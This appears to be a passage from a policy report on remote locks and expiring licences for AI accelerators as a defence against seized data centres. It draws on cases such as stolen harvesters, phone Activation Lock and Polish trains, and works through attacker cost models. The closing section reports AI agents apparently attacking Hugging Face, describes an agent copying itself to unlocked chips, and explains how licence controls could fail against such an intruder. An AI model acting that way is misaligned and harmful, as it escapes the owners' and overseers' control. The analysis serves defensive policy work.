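| Heat and data links | Little heat, no fast links | Up to 1,200 watts for a B200, 900 gigabytes a second for an H100 |
| Other protection | Armed troops and frequent inspections | Mostly ordinary data-centre security |
| How many a captor needs | One | Often tens of thousands |
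| What a lock leaves behind | Weapons-grade uranium or plutonium | Memory, boards and cooling equipment |

A warhead is much easier to lock than an AI chip because its owner hopes never to use it. If the link to headquarters fails for a week in peacetime, the warhead stays locked without loss, whereas every AI chip on a one-day licence would stop working. The warhead can also sit sealed in a bunker for years, but a tamper-responding enclosure for AI chips would have to let out heat and carry data while technicians worked on the machines around it.

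Warheads are also guarded by armed troops, and nobody may approach one alone, so the lock has to keep a weapon safe only if those protections fail. If a government wanted to take over a data centre in its own country, the lock might be the only serious protection left, because the police and the courts would be on the government's side.

But a warhead's lock has to meet a much higher standard than a chip's, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Anderson writes that the designers expected a government that stole a shipment of bombs to sacrifice some of them, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. If it stole 20 bombs and had an independent 10% chance of defeating each lock, it would have an 88% chance of getting at least one working bomb. The same success rate on 100,000 captured chips would yield about 10,000 working ones, only half of the 20,000 assumed earlier for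 nuclear weapons modelling, and the captor would have ruined the other 90,000. A lock far too weak for a warhead could therefore be good enough for chips, provided that defeating one lock did not let the captor unlock every chip.

The material in a locked warhead is also more useful to a captor than the material in a locked chip. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are among the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain, and a captor with a good laboratory might build a new weapon from them. Sinovets notes that Kravchuk sought American money for a plant in Ukraine to dismantle warheads, and the same plant might have allowed the country to rebuild them in an emergency. A locked accelerator yields only spare parts, and nobody can turn its silicon into a new chip.

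## Stolen tractors, stolen phones and locked trains

Ordinary machines with software locks end up with the wrong people far more often than warheads do, so more is known about what those people try next. Soldiers and street thieves have tried to bypass the lock, sell the machine for parts, or trick the owner into unlocking it. A Polish railway workshop hired hackers to get past the software locks on trains.

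### The harvesters from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in a grain-growing part of southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the next few weeks, troops emptied the city's Agrotek dealership, which sold John Deere farm machinery. According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, they first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. They eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including $300,000 combines.

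Some of the machines went only to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, and the dealer's side could track them by GPS to the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN's contact in Melitopol said the people who now had the harvesters could not even turn them on, because someone had locked them remotely.

The machines then sat on a farm near Grozny. The contact believed that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they would make some money even if they had to sell the harvesters for spare parts. Nobody has reported what the parts would fetch. At an illustrative fifth of the original price, they would have brought in $1 million, and the thieves had paid only for transport.

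Most of this account comes from that one contact, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons, but parts of it have other support. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that the dealer posted several times on Facebook about the theft of John Deere harvesters and machines made by Väderstad, a Swedish company. Väderstad commented that the machines had been locked remotely. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* describes a video of tractors and combines on flatbed trailers. It is therefore fairly certain that the theft happened, and likely that at least some machines were locked, but the story about the consultants is much less certain.

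The reports did not establish who had disabled the machines. John Deere had not answered questions when The Drive published *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022), and the big manufacturers had not replied to questions about the stolen equipment from the farm news service DTN when it published *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022). No later account of the machines has come to light, so the consultants may have succeeded.

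Some experts told the press at the time that a hacker could probably get the machines working again. This seemed plausible because, according to DW, some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get round its repair restrictions. But software that allows repairs will not necessarily remove an anti-theft lock.

The lock seems to have been a kill command, and it probably worked because the machines could still receive it. They were still reporting their position from Chechnya, so their radio link was working. If the soldiers had disconnected the antennas in Melitopol, the harvesters might have run. An expiring licence would have disabled them even without a radio link.

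The lock did not prevent the theft either. The thieves hauled heavy machinery 700 miles before discovering it was locked, so they presumably did not know about the lock or did not expect anyone to use it. A lock can deter only attackers who know about it beforehand.

### Phone locks since 2013

Apple introduced such a lock for iPhones, called Activation Lock, in September 2013 as part of the iOS 7 operating system. AppleInsider's *Apple's Activation Lock drives iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco* explains that the feature ties a phone to its owner's iCloud account. Nobody can erase the phone and set it up again until Apple has checked the owner's account details.

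A thief can easily keep a stolen iPhone off the network. But the owner's passcode still protects the screen, so to sell it as a working phone he has to erase it, and an erased phone needs Apple's approval before anyone can use it. If Activation Lock is on, Apple refuses to activate the phone without the owner's password. Staying offline therefore doesn't help the thief, just as it wouldn't help someone holding a chip with an expired licence. Unlike such a chip, though, the phone needs permission only when someone sets it up.

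According to The Register (2015), Samsung followed with a similar lock in its Galaxy S5 in April 2014, and Microsoft built one into Windows Phone 8.1. A California law required such locks on smartphones sold in the state from July 2015. Apple's lock was optional at first, and PYMNTS reports that the company made it the default only in September 2014, with iOS 8.

### Did the locks reduce theft?

Officials in three cities published police figures on phone theft in June 2014 (MacRumors, *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft*, 2014) and February 2015 (CIO, *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*, 2015).

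| City | iPhones, announced June 2014 | iPhones, announced February 2015 | All smartphones, announced February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Robberies down 38% | Down 40% | Down 27% |
| New York | Robberies down 19%, other thefts from people down 29% | Down 25% | Down 16% |
| London | Down 24% | No separate figure | Thefts from people down 40% |

The New York police commissioner, William Bratton, said making stolen phones harder to sell had "a direct correlation" to the fall in crime. He and the other officials who released the figures had campaigned for the locks, so they had a stake in the result.

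CIO reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% from 2013 to 2014. If that is right, and if iPhone thefts had merely followed the general trend, there would have been 78 in 2014 for every 100 the year before. There were 60, which is 23% fewer. Roughly half of the 40% fall in iPhone thefts might therefore have happened without the lock. But phones were often stolen, so the lock may also have contributed to the general fall.

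If half of the stolen smartphones in each city were iPhones, thefts of other makes would have fallen by only about 7% in New York and 14% in San Francisco, compared with 25% and 40% for iPhones. Apple had the lock first, so we would expect this pattern if the lock worked. But the difference might also have other causes, such as changes in which phones people carried.

The lock probably caused a substantial part of the sharp early fall in iPhone thefts, even though it was still optional then. A thief cannot tell from the outside whether the owner has turned it on. If half of all iPhones were locked, a stolen one would be worth much less on average, so thieves would have less reason to steal any iPhone, locked or not. Nobody can work out the lock's exact share of the fall from city totals like these.

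### The trade in parts and passwords

In London the improvement did not last. In early 2015 the mayor, Boris Johnson, announced that monthly phone thefts had halved since September 2013, or 20,000 fewer victims a year. That implies a fall from about 40,000 thefts a year to about 20,000. The Metropolitan Police counted about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, when practically every new phone had a lock. The two counts may not cover quite the same offences, but the difference is so large that theft has almost certainly risen a great deal.

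Many of the phones go abroad. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in a year. The investigation began on Christmas Eve 2024, when a victim traced a stolen iPhone to a warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where it was in a box with almost 900 others bound for Hong Kong. The police said street thieves were getting up to £300 for each phone.

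A locked phone can be worth stealing because repairers can use its screen, cameras and battery in other phones of the same model. Dealers in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics trade, buy locked phones to strip for parts. A thief on a bicycle can snatch a phone in a few seconds and will probably not be caught, so even a modest price for parts can make the theft worthwhile.

Some thieves avoid the problem by snatching a phone while it is unlocked and in use. A thief who had also watched the owner type the passcode could often use it to change the account password and turn off Activation Lock. In January 2024 Apple introduced an optional setting that requires the owner's face or fingerprint for such changes, and an hour's wait for the most important ones when the phone is away from familiar places. Snatching an unlocked phone resembles quietly taking over a data centre, because the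 new holder starts with chips that still have permission to run.

Other thieves contact the owner. They pose as Apple and send a text message saying that the phone has been found, with a link to a fake login page. If the owner enters the password there, the thieves can use it to remove the lock. Some owners have received threats instead. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre warned about the fake messages in late 2025. It said that thieves use them because there is no known technical way round the lock, and that they may get the owner's number from the message a lost phone can display for whoever finds it.

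Because the lock is strong, thieves now target a person who can open it rather than the phone. Someone holding locked AI chips could similarly put pressure on whoever holds the licence keys. Phone thieves can send the same false message to thousands of people and need only a few to believe it. A licensing authority would be much harder to fool, but one success could unlock a whole data centre.

Apple has also tried to make parts from stolen phones worth less. Since iOS 18, released in September 2024, an iPhone repaired with certain parts from a locked phone requires the original owner's password before those parts will work fully. This resembles the component pairing proposed for AI servers. The smuggling that police uncovered in 2025 suggests that this protection has not ended the trade, although many phones in circulation are too old to have it.

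A lock might reduce the value of a stolen accelerator more than that of a stolen phone. Thieves can easily take a locked phone apart and sell the parts, which fit millions of other phones. They can't unplug an H100's memory and put it in another machine, though they could still sell parts from the rest of the server.

### Trains that would not start

The people who had the Melitopol harvesters and the stolen phones had no right to them. In Poland, software stopped trains that were in a workshop with their owner's permission. Newag, which made the trains, denies programming them to stop.

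Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-west Poland, has 11 of Newag's Impuls 45WE trains. They need a major service after a million kilometres, and an independent company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract. SPS finished work on the first train in the spring of 2022, according to London Reconnections. It had followed the maintenance procedures, but the train would not start, and neither would others it serviced.

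ROLLINGSTOCK's *Newaggate* reports that SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million zlotys (about €500,000) as a result. The operator sent trains back to Newag, which got them running for an extra fee.

SPS then hired Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, members of a Polish hacking group called Dragon Sector. They spent two months analysing the trains' software before getting the trains working, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Their findings became public in December 2023.

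They concluded that the software stopped the trains on purpose under certain conditions. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) describes two of these conditions. In one, the software counted the days a train had stood still and immobilised it if the number got too high. A train in regular service would hardly ever reach that number, but one undergoing a major service would. In the other, the software used satellite positioning to detect when a train was at an independent workshop and locked it there. ROLLINGSTOCK adds that some trains stopped after a million kilometres, and that several would not start after 21 November 2022.

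Poland's computer emergency response team considered the hackers' conclusions credible. The hackers had also got the trains moving, which is hard to explain if they had misunderstood the software.

Koleje Mazowieckie, which runs trains around Warsaw, defeated the location check without needing to analyse the code. It disconnected the satellite receiver, according to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*. The software locked a train when it detected a forbidden location, so a train with no location signal could run. An AI chip whose licences depended on a location check would eventually stop working if disconnected, because it would get no new licence.

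The trains are the clearest of these cases of people with physical access to a machine removing its software lock. Three people did it in two months, without a state's laboratory or budget. The 11 trains are the same model, so most of the difficult work had to be done only once, even if the conditions varied from train to train. A government that had seized a data centre could assign hundreds of engineers to a similar problem.

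But two months is probably far too short an estimate for an AI chip. The trains' lock depended mainly on nobody getting at its program and studying it, and the hackers could do both. A usage licence depends only on a private key held elsewhere and a sound root of trust, not on keeping its workings secret. A lock added to a chip's ordinary software, without a root of trust, might last no longer than the one on the trains.

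### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag denies that it deliberately caused faults in its trains. In a statement reported in Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*, the company said that nobody had produced any proof that it had intentionally installed faulty software. It also said that it had been telling the authorities since 2022 about unauthorised interference with the trains' software.

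Newag demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service at once, saying that hackers had tampered with them and they might be unsafe. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* found that Newag could not substantiate this. Newag later acknowledged that the hackers had not modified the trains' controller software, which weakens its safety argument considerably.

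Newag sued SPS and the hackers in Warsaw in 2024 (Krechetov and Savenkova, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, July 2024). It is claiming about 6.45 million zlotys ($1.7 million) for copyright infringement and unfair competition. In a second case, in Gdańsk, it is claiming 5.1 million zlotys ($1.36 million), mainly for damage to its reputation. Both cases were undecided in March 2026, according to Spider's Web. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. No court is known to have ruled on whether Newag installed the locks.

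Part of the dispute is about who may examine a machine's software. Newag argues in its white paper, *Biała księga chronologia* (2025), that only someone with a right to use a program may decompile it, or turn it back into a form that people can read. It says that the hackers and SPS lacked that right, as did Lower Silesian Railways, which never bought a licence for the control software. On this view, a railway that owns a train may still have no right to decompile its software to find out why the train has stopped.

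The hackers' supporters point to rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union that allow people to analyse a program to correct errors. iFixit thinks the rulings are less clear on whether people may also alter the program. Many security specialists see the lawsuits as an attempt to scare researchers into silence.

According to the researchers, the trains that Lower Silesian Railways bought contained locks that the operator had not been told about. After this case, a government asked to accept a lock on its chips, on the promise that the owner will use it only after a seizure, may wonder what else the chips contain. It would have more reason to trust the lock if independent engineers could inspect its design.

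Lawsuits like Newag's make such inspections riskier for researchers. The threat of a lawsuit would not stop an army or a host government from taking captured chips apart, because neither has much to fear from a copyright claim. A chipmaker that threatened researchers could end up with a lock that nobody had tested in public before an attacker got hold of it. If the chipmaker let researchers attack the lock first, it could correct mistakes before making the design permanent in silicon.

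## Whether locks would change an attacker's decision

Wrecking or locking property has often stopped a captor from using it, but how long that lasted depended mostly on the captor's resources and time. The table covers cases in which someone captured the property. It leaves out American warheads with coded locks and the chipmaking machines in Taiwan because there is no public record of anyone capturing either.

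| Property | Who held it | How long denial lasted | What value remained | What ended the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maikop oil fields, wrecked | German army | The whole occupation, under six months | At most about 1% of pre-war output | Nothing, before the Soviets returned |
| East Indies oil fields, mostly lightly wrecked | Japanese forces | Three months to over two years, depending on the refinery | 70% of pre-war output after a year | New equipment and oil workers from Japan |
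| Strategic warheads in Ukraine, with launch control in Moscow | Ukraine, by inheritance | Until the last ones left in 1996 | Bargaining power and weapons-grade uranium | Nothing |
| Harvesters from Melitopol, locked remotely | Russian soldiers | Unknown | Spare parts | Unknown |
| iPhones with Activation Lock | Street thieves | Until someone gets the owner's password | Up to £300 a phone | Fake messages and stolen passcodes |
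| Newag trains, stopped by software | A workshop, with the owner's permission | Two months after hackers started work | Full use afterwards | Three hackers who analysed the software |

The hackers studied the trains' software, and phone thieves tricked owners into giving up their passwords. There is no sign that anyone in these cases got past a lock by working out its code.

Most of the captors took the property anyway. Germany and Japan attacked even though they expected demolition, and the soldiers in Melitopol apparently did not expect a lock. Only the phone locks seem to have changed what thieves did, at least for a few years. Phone thieves sell phones regularly, so they soon learn what a locked one fetches. A government considering seizing a data centre has no such experience.

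The table may still make locks look like a weaker deterrent than they are, because it contains only things that somebody took and would leave out a harvester that thieves passed over because of its lock. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, makes a similar criticism of the political scientist Peter Liberman, who studied five occupations of industrial societies and concluded that ruthless conquerors can profit from conquest. Conquerors tend to avoid countries that would be hard to subdue, so Liberman's cases probably included too many easy ones. The police figures on phones avoid this problem because they count thefts before and after the lock was introduced.

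### The attacker's arithmetic

A simple model, in which all the figures are assumptions, can show when breaking a lock would be worthwhile. Each chip costs $35,000, so 100,000 chips are worth $3.5 billion. Finding a way to unlock them costs $1 billion and takes a year, during which the chips lose half their value. The method then works on 80% of them. The attacker would have working chips worth 3.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $1.4 billion, or $0.4 billion after subtracting the $1 billion cost of finding the method.

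The table repeats this for a smaller and a larger seizure. Its fourth column adds 40 hours of laboratory work per chip, at $200 an hour. The last column covers the case where the seizer gives up on unlocking the chips and sells the servers for parts, at a tenth of the chips' price.

| Chips seized | Price when new | Left after a $1 billion search | Left if each chip also needs $8,000 of work | Sold for parts |
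|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.35 billion | –$0.86 billion | –$0.94 billion | $0.035 billion |
| 100,000 | $3.5 billion | $0.4 billion | –$0.4 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $35 billion | $13 billion | $5 billion | $3.5 billion |

If unlocking requires no work on individual chips, it becomes profitable at about 71,000 chips. The search costs the same for any number of chips, so the lock protects the largest clusters least. If work on individual chips cost more than $14,000 each, unlocking would never be profitable.

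Even if the chips stayed locked, a seizer could immediately sell 100,000 of them for parts for $0.35 billion. Unlocking would bring in $0.47 billion, including parts from the fifth of the chips that stayed locked, so a year of difficult work would earn only $0.12 billion more. Many seizers would probably not attempt it. The time left on the licences would add little, since 15 days is about 1% of a chip's life, or $35 million for the whole cluster.

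If the seizer takes the better option each time, the lock removes 90% of the value of 10,000 chips, 87% of the value of 100,000 and 61% of the value of a million. Whether that prevents an attack depends on what the seizer expects the attack to cost. For 100,000 chips, the lock changes the decision only if that cost is between $0.47 billion and $3.5 billion. Below that range the seizer would take the chips despite the lock, and above it the seizer would leave them alone even if they were unlocked.

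A cluster of that size is nearly ready in Abu Dhabi. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the opening phase of a larger campus, could hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. But Stargate UAE as a whole is a $30 billion project with American partners, and more than $100 billion of major AI projects are under construction across the Gulf, according to EnterpriseAM. A takeover would put much of that at risk, so in normal times it would probably cost the UAE far more than $3.5 billion, and a lock would not change its decision.

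A crisis could change this. If the American partners had already pulled out, the UAE would no longer lose them by seizing the chips. With less to lose, it might seize a cluster only if it had no lock, or it might find even a locked cluster worth taking.

### What the model leaves out

The market price may be a poor guide to what the chips are worth to a government that cannot buy them. If a state under an embargo valued each chip at $70,000, it would be left with $1.8 billion from 100,000 chips, instead of $0.4 billion. In a war, a government might care very little about the price.

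A government could also start searching for a way around the locks before the seizure. The UAE can buy the same models of chip legally, and ruining 100 of them in a laboratory would cost $3.5 million. If the method were ready by the takeover, the chips would not lose half their value while locked. After subtracting the $1 billion cost of the search, $1.8 billion of that value would remain. An invader could prepare in the same way with smuggled chips.

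But the model also assumes that the search succeeds. If the seizer has to spend the full $1 billion before finding out whether it does, trying to unlock 100,000 chips is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 71%. For a million chips, a chance of just over 7% is enough. A chipmaker could therefore deter a medium-sized seizure by making success doubtful, but it would need a very strong lock to deter someone who could take a million chips.

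An unlocking method that works once may also work on later captures. If reusing it costs nothing, the next 100,000 chips would yield $2.8 billion, because the seizer could unlock them immediately. Even 10,000 chips, which were not worth unlocking at first, would yield $280 million. A government that expected to seize 100,000 chips on three occasions could spend up to $7 billion on finding a method before it lost money. It might even seize a small cluster at a loss to practise for a larger one.

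The captured chips do not all need to be in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one, and warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Spreading the Emirati campus over several sites may therefore be less of an obstacle than it looks today to a government that seizes all of them.

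A government that kept its method of opening the chips secret might use it for years, unless each chip was also expensive to open. In the model, $8,000 of work per chip would reduce the yield of the second 100,000 chips from $2.8 billion to $2 billion, and $28,000 per chip would reduce it to zero.

### Spoils and the offence-defence balance

In political science, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to take something compared with holding it. The classic work on it is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that steps a state takes to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage, and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

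Later writers proposed ways to measure the offense-defense balance. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, suggests asking how likely a determined aggressor is to conquer a state with similar resources, or how large a resource advantage the aggressor would need. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

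None of these measures includes the value of the territory. Suppose an owner spends $100 million on guarding a data centre, and an attacker would have to spend $300 million to capture it. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is then 3. Adding a lock doesn't change the cost of capturing the building. If the lock costs $35 million and counts as part of the defence, the ratio drops to 2.2, as if attacking had become easier.

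The result changes completely if "taking" a data centre means getting working chips out of it. The attacker must then also pay for the $1 billion search, and the ratio rises to 9.6. This measure seems more sensible for an attacker who wants computing power, though the usual one concerns territory.

By the usual definition, the value of the spoils is part of the motive for attack. Brooks and Liberman both treat it that way, and Liberman gives two reasons to study it separately. If conquest is profitable, states that want to expand have more reason to upset the peace, and other states have to rely entirely on means such as armies and alliances to stop them. Similarly, the owner of a data centre whose chips have no locks depends entirely on guards and diplomacy.

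Many scholars think that conquering a rich country is no longer profitable, because its people resist with strikes, sabotage and deliberately slow work. Liberman argues that a ruthless conqueror can suppress such resistance. An unlocked data centre would be unusually convenient to conquer, because chips cannot resist in these ways. A lock would provide some of the missing resistance, and coercion could help the captor get past it only if someone with access to the keys was within reach.

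Brooks thinks the gains from conquering the most advanced economies have declined, partly because companies now spread production over many countries. A conqueror gets only the parts of the production chain on the captured territory. This dispersion protects a chip factory much better than a data centre full of finished accelerators.

But captured property can also affect the balance itself when it helps the captor conquer more. Van Evera calls resources "more cumulative" when conquest is easy, because states can use small gains to make larger ones. In the First World War, retreating defenders destroyed their railways. Track widths also differed between countries, so invaders could not bring up troops as fast as the defenders could. The railways were hardly the reason for the invasion, but destroying them made it harder for the invaders to advance further.

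AI chips could be a motive for an attack, or they could shift the military balance. A government that wanted them for medical research would have a motive to seize them, but having them would not immediately strengthen its armed forces. A government that used captured chips to find weaknesses in other countries' networks might take the next data centre more easily. A lock that held for a year would prevent the attacker from using the chips in any war shorter than that. So the lock mainly affects the motive for a single seizure, but over a series of seizures it also affects the balance. A method of unlocking that works on later captures would affect the balance too.

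Van Evera found that beliefs about the balance between offence and defence had even larger effects than the balance itself. The Germans advanced on Maikop with false confidence, but an attacker who overrated a lock might leave a badly protected data centre alone. Chipmakers would therefore gain from letting outsiders attack the lock in public, provided the lock withstood the attacks.

### Who finds the flaws first

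Simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggest that when both sides invest more, the attacker gains if spending is low and the defender gains once it is high enough.

This could happen with a lock. Suppose, for example, that a lock has ten flaws, the attacker and the chipmaker have the same chance of finding each flaw, and the chipmaker fixes all those it finds. If that chance is 10%, the attacker has a 61% chance of finding at least one flaw that remains unfixed. If both sides work harder and their chance of finding each flaw rises to 50%, the attacker's overall chance rises to 94%. It falls to about 9% only when the searches are nearly complete, with a 99% chance of finding each flaw.

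If a lock is built into silicon, the chipmaker has to do nearly all its testing for flaws before production, while whoever seizes the chips can keep looking for years. A modest testing programme might therefore be little better than none.

### Making the threat believable

A dead-man lock has a clear advantage over a plan to blow up a factory because the chips stop when their licences run out, without anyone having to give an order during an invasion. The attacker can't rely on the owner losing their nerve or failing to react in time.

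A dead-man design makes the threat to stop the chips believable, but not the threat to keep them stopped, because the licensing authority could later give way and sign new licences.

Advocates of scorched earth also combine it with other defences. According to the U.S. Army War College, McKinney and Harris wanted the United States to sell Taiwan the most cost-effective weapons against an invasion, and Taiwan's leaders to prepare for a long insurgency. Those measures would make the island harder to take and hold, while the threat to TSMC would make it less valuable. The owner of a data centre would likewise need to make the site harder to seize, since locked chips would keep some of their value.

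### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Locks on chips cannot deter strikes that damage data centres, like those in the 2026 war with Iran. Amazon said that "objects" struck one of its data centres in the UAE on 1 March and caused a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). EnterpriseAM reports that Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the UAE in the first days of the war, and that a nearby strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain. A second Bahraini site was damaged in April. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

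In September, Amazon still could not restore its cloud services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. The company said it had run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved before the region went offline. Iran caused this without capturing any chips. Just Security's analysts believe Iran attacked the Gulf states to push Washington towards a ceasefire, and for that purpose it did not matter whether the chips had locks.

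Iran has also threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and communications facilities linked to American shareholders, in a video that showed Stargate UAE. It said it would do this if America attacked its power plants, so it was using the data centre to deter those attacks. Locks on the chips would not have weakened the threat, because Iran was threatening to destroy the data centre rather than use it.

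In some cases, a lock could lead an attacker to destroy a cluster with missiles instead of seizing it. For example, an attacker might gain $3.5 billion from using the cluster and $1 billion from depriving the owner of it, while capture would cost $1 billion and bombing $0.2 billion. Without a lock, the attacker would come out $3.5 billion ahead by capturing the cluster and $0.8 billion ahead by bombing it. If a lock cut the chips' value to the attacker to $0.47 billion, the net gain from capture would also fall to $0.47 billion, making bombing the better choice. The owner would then lose chips that they might otherwise have recovered.

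Strikes call for different measures, such as the nets, jamming, air defences and underground buildings that EnterpriseAM's experts mention. The consultant Jesse Marks told Semafor that contracts should allow critical AI systems to move to secure sites in allied countries "within minutes". These measures compete with locks for the same money. Just Security's analysts assumed that war insurance would cost 0.5% of a data centre's capital cost each year. On $3.5 billion of chips, that is $17.5 million a year, so a lock that added 1% to their price would cost as much as two years of insurance. Missiles are clearly a more pressing danger in the Gulf at present than seizure.

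Locks might also encourage companies to put more chips within range of those missiles, because owners who no longer worried about seizure would have one less reason to keep their clusters at home.

### An easier way to disable a rival

Some attackers want a rival's chips to stop working. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage foreign AI projects that threaten their survival, starting with espionage and covert tampering. If those failed, states might launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems and, as a last resort, use missiles. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

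Such a state would probably find the licensing authority easier to attack than a million chips in ten countries. The authority is the kind of single point of failure that Nvidia warned about. An attack that took the authority offline might at first look like an ordinary fault.

A million chips at $35,000 each lose about $24 million of working life for each day they are idle. If the licensing authority failed for ten days, their owner would lose around $228 million with one-day licences, but only $40 million with 30-day licences that expire on different days. Shorter licences give someone who seizes the chips less time to use them, but they also increase the damage a saboteur can do by disabling the authority. The lock therefore makes this kind of sabotage more attractive to an attacker.

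Hendrycks and colleagues also see a possible use for off-switches that several states control jointly. Each state could then stop a project it feared without bombing anything, which might make the standoff more stable. A data-centre owner worried about seizure would probably not want foreign governments to have that power.

### Buyers who prefer unlocked chips

If the US government holds the key to chips that G42 has paid for, it can disable them during an unrelated dispute. By Jervis's reasoning, such a safeguard can make an ally feel less secure, because it also works as a weapon.

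*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China as a viable alternative supplier of AI infrastructure for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China has less advanced technology but does not tightly control its chip exports.

The more buyers distrust the key-holder, the more performance they would give up to get an unlocked chip. Suppose a buyer sees a 5% chance each year that Washington will permanently stop renewing the licences. Over four years, the buyer would expect to lose about 10% of the chips' working life, so an unlocked rival would have to offer at least 90% as much computing for the same money. American chips could keep that customer if their lead were bigger than that. But a government that planned to run its hospitals or air defences on the chips might care more about the worst case than the average, and accept much slower unlocked chips.

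The United States could more easily have insisted on locks before July 2026, when Emirati buyers still needed individual export licences. According to Just Security, the July rule dropped the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and the UAE made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia in return. Washington could tighten the rule again, but it would then be asking for something the UAE has already avoided, and chips delivered in the meantime would have no lock.

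If only some customers accept locks, an attacker can seize the unlocked chips instead. Locks would still protect the owners who had them, but would do little to reduce the number of usable chips available to a determined government.

### Takeover through a network

A lock is least effective against an intruder who uses the chips without moving them, because the licences keep renewing. Such an intruder can use a stolen password to submit jobs to the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips. A licence request does not show whose job a chip is running, and attestation may not help if the job runs on approved software.

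The intruder could be an AI agent. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that a swarm of the company's own agents had probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Entering another organisation's systems does not show that an agent could hold a large cluster of accelerators for long.

Once the owner notices the intruder, refusing to renew the licences is usually the slowest remedy:

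| Remedy | How soon the intruder's work stops | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the stolen password | Minutes | The intruder has other accounts, or controls the scheduler |
| Cut the power | Minutes | The owner cannot get anyone on site to do it |
| Refuse renewal of one-day licences | 12 hours on average, 24 at most | The intruder can still obtain licences |
| Refuse renewal of 30-day licences | 15 days on average, 30 at most | The intruder can still obtain licences |

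Refusing to sign for chips becomes useful when the faster remedies fail. For example, an intruder might have locked the administrators out of a data centre abroad, and the local operator might refuse to cut the power. Or an agent might be running on rented chips in dozens of data centres. The authority could stop signing for all the affected chips it knew about without having to persuade each operator to act. Refusing to sign would also be a backstop if staff on site were following the intruder's forged instructions.

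If an intruder were using 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, refusing licences for the whole cluster would also stop the 95,000 chips doing legitimate work. Separate licences for each chip would let the licensing authority stop only the 5,000, as long as the owner could identify them. But an intruder who controlled the scheduler could move the jobs to other chips before the licences ran out.

The intruder might also control the computer that requests the licences. Someone outside the data centre would then have to confirm over a separate channel that the requests were genuine. Nobody would do that carefully every day for years, so daily licences would almost certainly be approved automatically, and a patient intruder could keep getting them. One compromise would be to issue daily licences automatically, but only for a week after a person last confirmed that the owner controlled the cluster.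 An intruder exposed by that check would lose the use of the chips within a day, but one who went unnoticed would keep it for at least another week.

Even disabling seized chips promptly would not undo a theft of model weights or stop an AI agent that had already copied itself to unlocked chips.
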